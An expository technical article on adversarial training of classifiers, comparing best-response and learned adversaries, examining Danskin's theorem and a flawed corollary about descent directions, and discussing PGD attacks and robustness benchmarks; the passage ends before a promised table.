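# Best-response and learned adversaries in adversarial training, and whether the training objective is fixed

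## Two kinds of adversary and what a fixed objective means

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, called the learner, to examples that an adversary has altered to make it fail. The aim is to make the learner robust. The adversary can be a calculation that starts from scratch at every step and looks for the worst alteration against the current learner. It can also be a second trained system, which keeps its parameters from one step to the next and improves alongside the learner. Researchers usually describe training against the calculation as descent on one fixed worst-case loss, and training against the trained system as a game. It is not obvious that the two differ in this way, partly because practical versions of both adversaries are approximations, and partly because "fixed objective" can mean several things.

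### Losses, attacks and the min-max problem

A model with parameters θ takes an input x and returns an answer. The loss L is a number that measures how bad the answer is, given the correct label y. Its gradient with respect to θ, written ∂L/∂θ, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training steps the other way, over and over:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∂L/∂θ

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If η is small enough and the gradient is not zero, the loss on those examples goes down.

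An attack applies the same calculus to the input x, holding θ fixed and looking for a small change δ that raises the loss. An input changed in this way to mislead the network is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a pig that a network takes for an airliner after a change too faint to see.

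How δ is chosen matters far more than its size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an experiment on handwritten digits in which an attack could shift each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. An ordinary network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong, and adversarial training reduced that to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another.

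The perturbation set is the set of changes the adversary is allowed to make. For images, it usually allows each pixel to change by at most ε, but it can instead allow small rotations or limit the overall distance from the original image. The perturbation set is part of the objective, so changing ε during training also changes the loss.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put these pieces together into one problem:

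minimize over θ the average, over examples (x, y), of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. Each example gets its own perturbation, so δ can also stand for all the perturbations together, and L(θ, δ) for the resulting average loss. The worst-case loss φ(θ) is the maximum of L(θ, δ) over all allowed δ.

φ has a formula in one simple case, logistic regression, which is a linear classifier with weights w, offset b and labels y = ±1. Its loss is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). An adversary that can move each coordinate by up to ε does the most damage by moving every coordinate the full distance, in the direction opposite to the sign of y times its weight. This lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). The perturbation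 δ no longer appears, and the loss is an ordinary function of the parameters. Deep networks have no such formula, so a training program has to search for δ.

The min-max form is much older than neural networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald. Schneeweiss (2005) recounts in *Abraham Wald* that a 1939 article by Wald already had the main ideas, though not always under their present names, and that a 1950 book developed them. In Wald's theory, a statistician chooses a rule for turning data into decisions. The rule's risk is its expected loss in a given state of the world, and a minimax rule has the smallest possible maximum risk over all states. The theory treats this as a game between the statistician and Nature. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, began with theorems about two-person games, then applied them to statistics and showed that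 minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. Nature chooses one state for the whole problem, whereas the adversary in adversarial training chooses a new δ for each example, and a program has to compute that choice thousands of times.

### Two training loops

The two kinds of adversary differ in how the program gets δ. For the learned adversary, g(x; ψ) is the perturbation that a system with parameters ψ produces for input x, and τ is the adversary's learning rate divided by the learner's.

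| Stage | Best-response adversary | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Choose starting values for θ | Choose starting values for θ and ψ |
| 1. Data | Draw a batch of examples | Draw a batch of examples |
| 2. Adversary | Search from scratch for the δ* that maximizes L(θₜ, δ) | Take k steps that raise the loss: ψ ← ψ + τη · ∂L/∂ψ, then set δ = g(x; ψ) |
| 3. Learner | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∂L/∂θ, evaluated at δ* | θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · ∂L/∂θ, evaluated at δ |
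| Kept for the next step | θ | θ and ψ |

The best-response column follows the lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, who warn students not to confuse the method with a generative adversarial network (GAN). The learned-adversary column has the form of the GAN algorithm from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), in which a generator learns to produce fake data while a discriminator learns to tell fake from real. The generator is the learner and the discriminator is the adversary, although the discriminator judges samples rather than perturbing them.

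In both columns, the learner takes a gradient step on L that treats the adversary's output as a constant. The program with the best-response adversary needs to keep only θ between steps, while the one with the learned adversary must also keep the adversary's parameters.

### Order of play

Both loops can look like games. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so both players share a single payoff L(θ, δ), which the learner minimizes and the adversary maximizes. The solution to a game is an equilibrium, rather than a minimum as in an optimization problem. A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ*, δ*) where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) calls GAN training a game because each player's loss function depends on both players' parameters, but each player controls only its own.

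The order of the min and the max in the formula determines who moves first. In "minimize over θ the maximum over δ", the learner commits to θ and the adversary chooses δ in response. Swapping them to "maximize over δ the minimum over θ" makes the adversary commit first.

Matching pennies shows how much the order of play can matter. Each player lays down a coin, heads or tails. The adversary wins 1 from the learner if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the learner shows its coin first, the adversary matches it, and the adversary's payoff is +1. If the adversary shows first, the learner picks the other face, and the adversary's payoff is −1. No pair of faces is a Nash equilibrium, because the losing player would do better by turning its coin over.

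In a zero-sum game, going second never hurts. Take any θ′ and δ′. Then

min over θ of L(θ, δ′) ≤ L(θ′, δ′) ≤ max over δ of L(θ′, δ)

The left end does not involve θ′ and the right end does not involve δ′, so the inequality still holds for the δ′ that makes the left end largest and the θ′ that makes the right end smallest. Max-min is therefore never greater than min-max. The two are equal in matching pennies if both players may toss their coins in secret, because the average payoff is then 0 whoever commits first. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees equality for every finite zero-sum game with randomized play. Equality also holds, under mild conditions, when the payoff is convex in θ and concave in δ.

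Neural networks satisfy neither of those conditions, and training normally ends with one θ rather than a random choice among several. In *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) give a smooth payoff with no equilibrium, sin(x + y), which behaves much like matching pennies. Whatever x the first player picks, the second can find a y that brings the sine to 1, so the worst-case function equals 1 everywhere, while max-min is −1. They also note that a solution to the min-max problem always exists if the payoff is continuous and both players choose from closed, bounded sets, so the worst-case loss can be well defined even when there is no equilibrium.

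In their account, adversarial training follows the min-max order, in which somebody picks a classifier and an attacker then looks for noise that defeats it. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, likewise make the classifier the leader and the adversary the follower. They prove that this game has a solution for networks of a given structure, and that this solution is the same as that of the min-max training problem.

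However, a training loop does not have to follow the order in the formula. In the learned-adversary loop, each side takes small steps against the latest version of the other, and nothing determines which side is responding to which. *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* (2019) criticizes a family of gradient algorithms for ignoring the sequential structure and treating the problem as a simultaneous game.

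### Three questions about a fixed objective

Here, a fixed objective is a single function of θ alone that stays the same throughout training and that the updates lower. Each of these three conditions should be checked separately.

The training objective is fixed if the learner's loss depends on θ alone, and not also on the adversary's history. If two training runs reach the same θ by different routes and the adversary's answer is a rule r(θ), both runs face the same loss, F(θ) = L(θ, r(θ)). The perturbed examples still change at every step because θ changes, but the function F stays the same. With a stored ψ, the two runs can face different losses at the same θ, unless θ determines ψ.

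*Is the update the gradient of that function?* Both loops hold the adversary's output constant while they differentiate. But if θ moves, the adversary's answer moves too, and the full derivative has a second term:

dF/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂δ) · (dr/dθ)

The learner's update uses only ∂L/∂θ, which leaves out how the adversary's attack changes with θ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a one-step attack that depends only on the sign of a gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero or undefined, so the learner cannot anticipate how the adversary will react. They also tried smooth attacks, which let the learner account for the reaction, but these helped much less, perhaps because they were easier to withstand. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, gives conditions under which the learner can safely ignore the reaction when the adversary plays an exact best response.

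With a learned adversary, one can also ask whether the joint update of θ and ψ is the gradient of some function. A smooth update rule can be a gradient only if its matrix of derivatives is symmetric. Jin and colleagues point out that simultaneous descent and ascent may fail this test, and that the parameters can then cycle.

Whether the updates lower φ(θ) is a separate question from whether they follow its gradient. A crude approximation to the gradient may still give a descent direction, meaning that a small enough step along it lowers φ, while a step that uses the exact gradient can overshoot if it is too large. It is also hard to check whether φ has fallen. Any particular attack gives a loss no higher than φ(θ), since φ is the maximum, so a falling training curve may mean that the learner has got better or that the attack has got worse.

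*Equilibria in adversarial supervised learning*, a forum post that works out an idea of Jessica Taylor's, considers an adversary that chooses examples in response to the learner's current hypothesis. Under convexity and continuity assumptions, there is always a hypothesis that does best on the examples the adversary chooses in response to it. But a different hypothesis may have a lower loss because the adversary responds to it with easier examples.

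A toy calculation makes the point. Let L = (θ − δ)² + δ², and let the adversary always answer θ with δ = (θ + 1)/2. This adversary has no memory, so the learner faces a fixed function, F(θ) = (θ² + 1)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0. An update that treats δ as a constant moves θ in the direction −(θ − 1), towards 1. Start it at 0 and small steps carry the loss from 1/2 up towards 1. The objective is fixed and the updates climb it. (This adversary does not choose the worst δ, so the example is no verdict on worst-case training.)

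The claim that a model "minimizes the worst-case loss" supports different conclusions depending on what training lowers. If training lowers φ, any two checkpoints can be compared by their values of φ, and a value near zero gives the guarantee that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues sought: no allowed perturbation will fool the model, at least on the examples that φ averages over. If training lowers some other function, or no single function, the formula describes only what training is hoped to achieve. The resulting model may then depend on learning rates, the adversary's starting values and the number of steps the adversary got per round, none of which appear in the formula.

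The original GAN paper, by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, acknowledges a gap of this kind between its proof and its experiments. It defines a "virtual training criterion", the payoff against the best possible discriminator, and shows that this measures how far the generated data are from the real data. The convergence proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, but in the experiments the discriminator took one gradient step per round. The paper reasons that it would stay near its optimum as long as the generator changed slowly enough. The paper also suggests a different generator loss for early training, when the original gives too weak a gradient. Goodfellow later noted that with this loss the game is no longer zero-sum and no single payoff describes it.

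## Danskin's theorem: when an exact best response gives a fixed loss

Against an exact best response, the learner's loss is by definition the worst-case loss φ(θ), but the learner's update still doesn't account for how the adversary would react. Danskin's theorem gives the slope of a maximum like φ, so we can use it to determine when the training loop follows the gradient of φ. John Danskin worked out the theorem in the 1960s, and his 1967 book on max-min theory applied it to the allocation of weapons. Mądry and colleagues brought it into adversarial training. The theorem is correct, but a corollary they presented with it is false.

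### The slope of a maximum

The theorem requires the perturbation set to be compact, which for a list of pixel changes means closed and bounded. It also requires the payoff L(θ, δ) to be continuous, with a gradient ∂L/∂θ that is continuous in θ and δ together. L does not have to be convex in θ or concave in δ.

The result concerns the directional derivative, the rate at which φ changes as θ sets off in a direction h:

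φ′(θ; h) = the limit, as t shrinks to 0 from above, of [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t

Write Δ*(θ) for the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum at θ. Then

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in Δ*(θ) of h · ∂L/∂θ(θ, δ)

Each maximizer has its own rate of change in the direction h, and φ changes at the largest of these rates.

A short proof shows where the conditions are needed. Let δ* be any maximizer at θ. After a step th the adversary could still play δ*, so φ(θ + th) is at least L(θ + th, δ*), and φ must rise at least as fast as the loss at δ*. This holds for every maximizer, so the slope of φ is at least the largest of their slopes. For the upper bound, let δₜ be a maximizer after the step. The adversary could have played δₜ before the step, so φ has risen by at most L(θ + th, δₜ) − L(θ, δₜ). Because the set of allowed perturbations is compact, some sequence of these δₜ converges to an allowed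 perturbation as t shrinks to zero. Continuity of L makes that limit a maximizer at θ, and continuity of the gradient makes the bound, divided by t, approach the slope of the loss at that maximizer. The slope of φ is therefore at most the largest slope of the loss among the maximizers at θ.

Many real networks violate the smoothness condition because they use the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, which has a corner at zero. Mądry and colleagues argue that these corners have measure zero, so training will not land on them. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) relies instead on a more general theorem that allows payoffs with corners. The theorem replaces the gradient with a set of vectors, the subdifferential, and one exact maximizer is enough to find a member of this set. A perturbation that is not a maximizer may give a useless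 direction, and the paper includes an example where the direction is zero and training stops.

Compactness can also fail. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), the adversary picks a probability distribution over perturbations rather than a single perturbation. The space of distributions may not be compact, so the paper adds assumptions to prove a similar result.

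### Why the adversary's reaction drops out

Suppose a single perturbation r(θ) gives a higher loss than all the others. The maximum in Danskin's formula then has only one candidate, so φ′(θ; h) = h · ∂L/∂θ for every h, and ∂L/∂θ is the gradient of φ. The learner can treat the attack as a constant and still do gradient descent on φ.

The chain rule shows why, at least when r(θ) varies smoothly. The learner's update leaves out the term (∂L/∂δ) · (dr/dθ), which is the effect of the adversary's own movement on the loss. If r(θ) lies in the interior of the perturbation set, then ∂L/∂δ is zero there, because otherwise a small move along ∂L/∂δ would raise the loss further. The omitted term is therefore zero, even though the best perturbation still moves when θ changes.

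On the boundary, ∂L/∂δ is usually not zero, since the adversary could raise the loss further by going past it. If each pixel has a limit of ε, any pixel with a nonzero derivative sits at its limit and stays there when θ changes slightly. Each pixel therefore has either a zero derivative or zero movement, so the product is zero. If the boundary is round, such as ‖δ‖ = ε, the perturbation can slide along it as θ changes. But at a maximum, ∂L/∂δ must point straight out of the surface, since otherwise the adversary could raise the loss by sliding. The derivative is perpendicular to the movement, so their product is again zero.

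We can check this by hand for logistic regression. The worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(z)), with z = ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b). Its gradient with respect to w is s · (ε sign(w) − yx), where s = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). If we instead hold the attack fixed, the attacked input is x − εy sign(w), and the gradient of the ordinary loss there is −sy · (x − εy sign(w)). Because y² = 1, the two gradients are equal. They can differ only if some weight is exactly zero, where every perturbation of that coordinate from −ε to ε gives the same loss and ‖w‖₁ is not differentiable.

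The earlier toy adversary, which set δ to (θ + 1)/2, did not give a best response, so ∂L/∂δ was 2 rather than 0 at that δ. The neglected term was large enough to make the update increase the loss.

### Strongly concave inner problems

One way to rule out ties is to make the inner problem strongly concave, meaning that the payoff curves downwards in δ at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖δ‖² for some μ > 0. If the perturbation set is convex, two different perturbations δ₁ and δ₂ cannot then both be maximizers, because their midpoint would have a payoff higher by at least (μ/8)‖δ₁ − δ₂‖².

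Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, obtain this property by penalizing large perturbations. In the simplest version, the adversary maximizes the loss minus (γ/2)‖δ‖², with no hard limit on δ. If the loss never curves upwards in δ by more than M, any γ above M makes this payoff strongly concave, with μ = γ − M. The penalty also keeps the maximizer finite.

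Strong concavity also lets us calculate a step size that is small enough. Let A be the fastest rate at which ∂L/∂θ changes with θ, and K the fastest rate at which it changes with δ. When θ moves, the best response moves at most K/μ times as far. The gradient of φ therefore changes at a rate of at most A + K²/μ. Without sampling noise, any learning rate below 2/(A + K²/μ) lowers φ at every step until the gradient reaches zero.

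This is the clearest case of a fixed objective that training provably lowers. But the objective is the penalized loss, not the worst-case loss within a radius of ε. ReLU networks also have corners, where no finite M works. In ordinary attacks on images, the loss being maximized is far from concave. Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima, with the loss dipping in the middle of the line between them. Danskin's theorem still applies in this case, but more than one perturbation could then reach the maximum loss.

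### The false corollary

Corollary A.2 of Mądry and colleagues states that for any maximizer δ̄, unique or not, −∂L/∂θ(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ as long as it is nonzero. Other papers treat this result as settled. For instance, *TEAM* (2020) cites Danskin's theorem as showing that gradients at inner maximizers give descent directions.

The proof sets h = ∂L/∂θ(θ, δ̄) and applies the theorem in the direction h. Since δ̄ is one of the candidates in the maximum, φ′(θ; h) ≥ h · h = ‖h‖², which is positive. From this the proof concludes that −h is a descent direction. But the inequality shows only that φ rises along +h. If φ had a gradient, turning around would reverse the sign of the slope. A function with a corner can rise both ways. What the corollary needs is a negative value for

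φ′(θ; −h) = max over δ in Δ*(θ) of −h · ∂L/∂θ(θ, δ)

Here δ̄ contributes −‖h‖², but another maximizer may contribute a positive number, and the maximum takes the largest.

Almost the same argument works when the inner problem is a minimum, and *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) uses it for that case. The theorem then has a minimum in place of the maximum, so −‖h‖² is an upper bound on the slope. When options tie for the minimum, the learner only has to improve one of them, whereas it has to improve every option tied for a maximum.

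Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, gives a counterexample in one dimension. The payoff is xδ, where x is the learner's parameter and δ lies between −1 and 1, so the maximum over δ is |x|. At x = 0 every δ gives the same payoff, and an adversary that chooses δ = 1 gives the learner a gradient of 1. A gradient descent step with step size η then moves the learner to −η and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to η, however small η is.

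The update can fail even when a descent direction exists, unlike at x = 0, which was already the minimum. Suppose that in two dimensions two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with gradients u = (2, 1) and v = (−1, 1). The direction (0, −1) lowers both losses at rate 1. But a step along −u changes the first loss at rate −u·u = −5 and the second at rate −u·v = +1, so φ rises at rate 1. A step along −v also fails, because it raises the first loss at rate 1.

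### Steps that go up and still make progress

To follow this example for a few more steps, let θ = (a, b), and let the two losses be 2a + b and −a + b, plus a constant that the table leaves out. The adversary picks the first perturbation at the initial tie, and after that picks whichever gives the higher loss.

| Updates so far | θ | Loss under first perturbation | Loss under second perturbation | φ(θ) |
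|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (−2η, −η) | −5η | η | η |
| 2 | (−η, −2η) | −4η | −η | −η |
| 3 | (0, −3η) | −3η | −3η | −3η |

The first update increases the worst-case loss, as the calculation predicted. But after three updates the learner is exactly where three steps along (0, −1) would have taken it, because the adversary switched to the perturbation that the first step was not computed from, and the errors cancelled.

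This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose that L is convex in θ, meaning that it never falls below its tangents, and let u be the gradient at any maximizer δ̄. For any other parameters θ′,

φ(θ′) ≥ L(θ′, δ̄) ≥ φ(θ) + u · (θ′ − θ)

A vector with this property is a subgradient of φ. Expanding the squared distance to θ′ after a step gives

‖θ − ηu − θ′‖² ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖² − 2η[φ(θ) − φ(θ′)] + η²‖u‖²

If θ′ has a lower worst-case loss than θ, a small enough step moves θ closer to θ′, even if the step raises φ. An arbitrary maximizer is therefore good enough for convex problems, though not for the reason in Corollary A.2.

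Several papers use the theorem in this convex form, where the mistake does no harm. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that the gradient at any one maximizer belongs to the subdifferential of the maximum. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) trains a classifier for people who change their features to get a better decision. The learner does not know the cost of these changes, and takes the subgradient at whichever cost maximizes the loss. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) treats each update in adversarial logistic regression as a subgradient step on a convex loss.

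A deep network's loss is not convex in θ, so this guarantee does not fully apply, but a weaker one holds if the loss is smooth. If L never curves downwards in θ by more than A, the subgradient inequality holds with an error of at most (A/2)‖θ′ − θ‖². A small step at any maximizer then brings the learner closer to every θ′ whose worst-case loss is lower by more than that error. This covers only nearby parameters that are clearly better.

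### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published the refutation of Corollary A.2 in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* and proposed a repair called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). Cevher, whose slides mark the corollary "proven wrong", is a coauthor. DDi collects several maximizers instead of relying on one, and looks for a direction that lowers the loss for all of them.

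Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe the calculation in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. The program runs the attack M times from different starting points to get M adversarial versions of the batch, and computes the gradient with respect to θ on each. It then combines the gradients using nonnegative weights that sum to 1, chosen to make the combined gradient as short as possible. It scales this gradient to length 1 and moves θ in the opposite direction.

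Let m be the shortest mixture of the gradients. Every gradient w in the collection satisfies m·w ≥ ‖m‖², since otherwise moving m slightly towards w would make it shorter. If m is nonzero, a small step along −m therefore lowers the loss under every perturbation. For u = (2, 1) and v = (−1, 1), the mixture with weight α on u is (3α − 1, 1), which is shortest at α = 1/3, so the step direction is (0, −1). If m is zero, as it is for |x| at 0, no direction lowers φ to first order.

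In practice, the program uses only M perturbations, which may not fully maximize the loss, while the set of true maximizers can be infinite. Latorre Gomez (2023), in *Robust Training and Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, calls DDi the first theoretically correct descent method for adversarial training. That description fits the formula, but an implementation is still subject to errors in its attack.

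The experiments compared DDi with ordinary training against a PGD attack, which repeatedly takes a gradient step on the input and moves the result back into the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, networks trained with DDi became robust faster early in training, and training was more stable. Latorre and colleagues obtained this early gain with smooth activation functions and without BatchNorm, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch. For networks with ReLU and BatchNorm, PGD training still did better. Latorre and colleagues list this as a limitation and say that current theory cannot explain it.

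That admission matters because image classifiers commonly use ReLU and BatchNorm. If ties were the main obstacle to adversarial training, a method that handles them should help in these classifiers too. This isn't a clean test, though, because ReLU breaks the theorem's smoothness condition and BatchNorm makes the loss on one image depend on the others in its batch. Cevher's slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, describe an ablation that puts back BatchNorm, ReLU and momentum, which the theory doesn't cover. They suggest, with a question mark, that DDi plus "Graduate Student Descent", a joking name for tuning by hand, may improve matters.

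DDi also changes the step length, which complicates any comparison. Raina and colleagues, again including Cevher, applied DDi to a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Under an attack that substitutes words, the model kept 61.1% accuracy, against 26.7% after PGD training and 20.4% after ordinary training. But the DDi model was almost 100% confident in nearly every answer, which left the attack with hardly any signal to guide its search. They traced this confidence to scaling the gradient to length 1. Ordinary training with the same scaling and no adversary reached 53.0% accuracy under the attack.

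Rescaling the model's confidence before attacking reduced DDi's accuracy to 23.1%. A version trained with seven attack steps instead of three kept 31.2% accuracy after rescaling, so some of the gain may be real. These experiments don't directly test the CIFAR-10 results, but they do mean that step length, as well as direction, could contribute to an early lead over PGD.

### How much ties matter

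The best argument for Corollary A.2 is that the ties that make it false are rare. Under the theorem's conditions, φ has a gradient at almost every θ. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) proves a version of the envelope theorem, a relative of Danskin's from economics, which assumes that the gradients exist and shows that they agree. So wherever φ has a gradient, every maximizer gives that same gradient, even if there are several. The corollary is therefore true at almost every θ, and randomly chosen starting parameters will almost surely not be an exception.

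Training moves toward low values of φ rather than staying at random points, and the minimum of a maximum is often at a tie, as it is for |x|, the maximum of x and −x. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) shows when setting all the coefficients to zero minimizes the robust loss. With zero coefficients, the prediction ignores the input, so all changes to the input give the same loss. The paper therefore checks whether the zero vector belongs to the subdifferential at that point, which the gradient from a single maximizer could not determine.

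A step can also raise φ when the learner is near a tie but not at one. In the two-dimensional example, start at (s, 0) for some small s > 0. The first perturbation is the only maximizer, and −u is a descent direction, but a step of size η along it raises φ if η is greater than 3s. The closer the learner gets to the tie, the smaller its steps must be to avoid raising φ, and a program with a fixed learning rate will keep stepping across the tie.

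Whether this happens much in real networks depends on the gradients at the competing perturbations. For a single example, a step along −u from a tie raises φ only if some other maximizer has a gradient more than 90 degrees away from u. In a batch, the averaged gradients have to conflict, so a few images with conflicting gradients are not enough if the rest agree. Cevher argues in a talk that optimized perturbations are typically not unique, and shows that attacks from different starting points end far apart with similar losses. This makes near-ties plausible, but the talk measures distances between perturbations, not angles between their gradients in θ. Two very different perturbations of a dog image may need much the same change to θ, one that raises the score for "dog".

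The practical evidence favours ordinary training. Cevher concedes in his lecture slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the attack is inexact, but that adversarial training still gives good robustness against the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

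Their CIFAR-10 curve also drops sharply each time they reduce the learning rate. A learner stepping back and forth across ties would produce such drops, but so would ordinary sampling noise, and we can't tell from the curve which caused them. The curve also plots the loss under a PGD attack rather than φ, so it is good evidence that φ is falling only if the attack comes close to the true maximum throughout training.

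## Projected gradient attacks as approximate best responses

No training program for a deep network computes the exact best response. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in general. Programs instead take a fixed number of gradient steps on the input and train on the resulting perturbation. How well this works depends on how close the steps come to the maximum loss, and also on the learner, because training changes the loss that the attack tries to maximize.

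### From one gradient step to many

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step attack that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used in 2014. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If the loss were linear in δ, a perturbation would raise it by g·δ, and an adversary that can move each pixel by up to ε would do best with

δ = ε · sign(g)

FGSM is an exact best response to a linear approximation of the loss. For a deep network, this approximation is accurate as long as the gradient hardly changes within the perturbation set.

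FGSM can fail badly when the loss is curved. Suppose δ is a single number between −1 and 1, and the loss is δ − 2δ². The slope at δ = 0 is 1, so FGSM with ε = 1 moves to δ = 1, where the loss is −1, lower than the loss of 0 before the attack. The maximum is 1/8, at δ = 1/4.

The projected gradient (PGD) attack takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

1. Start at a random point in the perturbation set.
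2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ at the current point.
3. Move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the sign of its gradient.
4. Project back into the perturbation set, by clipping any pixel that has moved beyond ±ε.
5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times, then pass the final δ to the learner.

On the loss δ − 2δ², PGD with α = 0.1 climbs from 0 to 0.3 and then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3. Both points have a loss of 0.12, close to the maximum of 0.125.

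Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, with pixel values from 0 to 255. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps. Each step requires another gradient computation through the whole network, so training with a seven-step attack takes roughly seven times as much computation as standard training.

### How close PGD comes to the maximum

To see whether PGD was missing perturbations with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, continuing until the loss levelled off. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set, but their losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss.

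This is good evidence about what gradient attacks can find but weaker evidence about φ because, as they acknowledge, all 100,000 runs could have missed a tall, narrow peak. The attack used in training also stopped after seven steps, whether or not the loss had levelled off.

Their CIFAR-10 results show how much the choice of attack matters. The three networks below have the same wide architecture, and the attacks use ε = 8.

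| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Against FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained against FGSM classified attacked images better than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to label leaking, in which the network can overfit to the restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces. The attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. The PGD-trained network showed no such collapse, but its accuracy fell another 4.2 points when the attack used 20 steps instead of the seven used in training. Its training loss therefore somewhat underestimated the worst-case loss.

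These figures date from 2017, and researchers have since had years to build stronger attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, and gives 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 model from that paper. That is only 1.8 points below the original 20-step result, so PGD had already found nearly all the errors that the later attacks could find. (Accuracy says nothing about how much further the loss could rise on images that the network already gets wrong.)

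For small networks, PGD's results can be compared with an exact answer. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used integer programming to calculate the true robustness of a small digit classifier. With ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, a PGD-trained network had 97.66% accuracy under a strong PGD attack and a verified accuracy of 96.7%, so the attack overestimated the network's robustness by less than one percentage point. The same calculation was too large to run at ε = 0.3 or on bigger datasets.

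Robust accuracy has risen a lot since 2017. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at ε = 8/255, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has 73.71% robust accuracy and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists 73.10% for MeanSparse under an attack adapted to the model, so even a standard benchmark attack can overstate robustness by a couple of points. Bunzel also finds that the robust models on this RobustBench leaderboard average 7.6 points lower accuracy on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

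The 2024 scaling study predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and estimates that human accuracy does too, because some perturbations at ε = 8/255 change what the image shows. If that is right, no learner can bring φ close to zero at this ε, and the guarantee Mądry and colleagues wanted would require a smaller perturbation set.

### What training against a truncated attack optimizes

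Let A(θ) be the perturbation that the attack reaches after a fixed number of steps from a fixed start. This adversary carries nothing over between training steps, so the learner's loss is again a fixed function of θ, F(θ) = L(θ, A(θ)). If the starts are random, F(θ) is the average loss over those starts.

The learner's update still drops the term for the attack's reaction, (∂L/∂δ) · (dA/dθ). This causes no error when the attack is a unique exact best response. But when an attack stops early, changing δ further could usually still increase the loss, so the dropped term may be nonzero.

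A small example shows what this can do. Let θ = (θ₁, θ₂) and

L = θ₁δ + θ₂δ²

The attack takes one gradient step of size 1 from δ = 0, where the slope is θ₁, so A(θ) = θ₁. The learner holds δ fixed and differentiates L to get (δ, δ²), which equals (θ₁, θ₁²) at δ = θ₁. This vector is not the gradient of any function of θ, because its matrix of derivatives is not symmetric: the first component has derivative 0 with respect to θ₂, while the second has derivative 2θ₁ with respect to θ₁. The learner's update therefore differs from the gradient of F = θ₁²(1 + θ₂), which is (2θ₁ + 2θ₁θ₂, θ₁²).

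Training still steadily reduces θ₁². Each update multiplies θ₁ by 1 − η, so θ₁² shrinks every time for any learning rate η between 0 and 2. The updates therefore lower a fixed function, although they do not follow its gradient and nobody set out to minimize it.

The table follows training from θ = (1, 2) with η = 0.1, where the adversary may choose any δ between −1 and 1.

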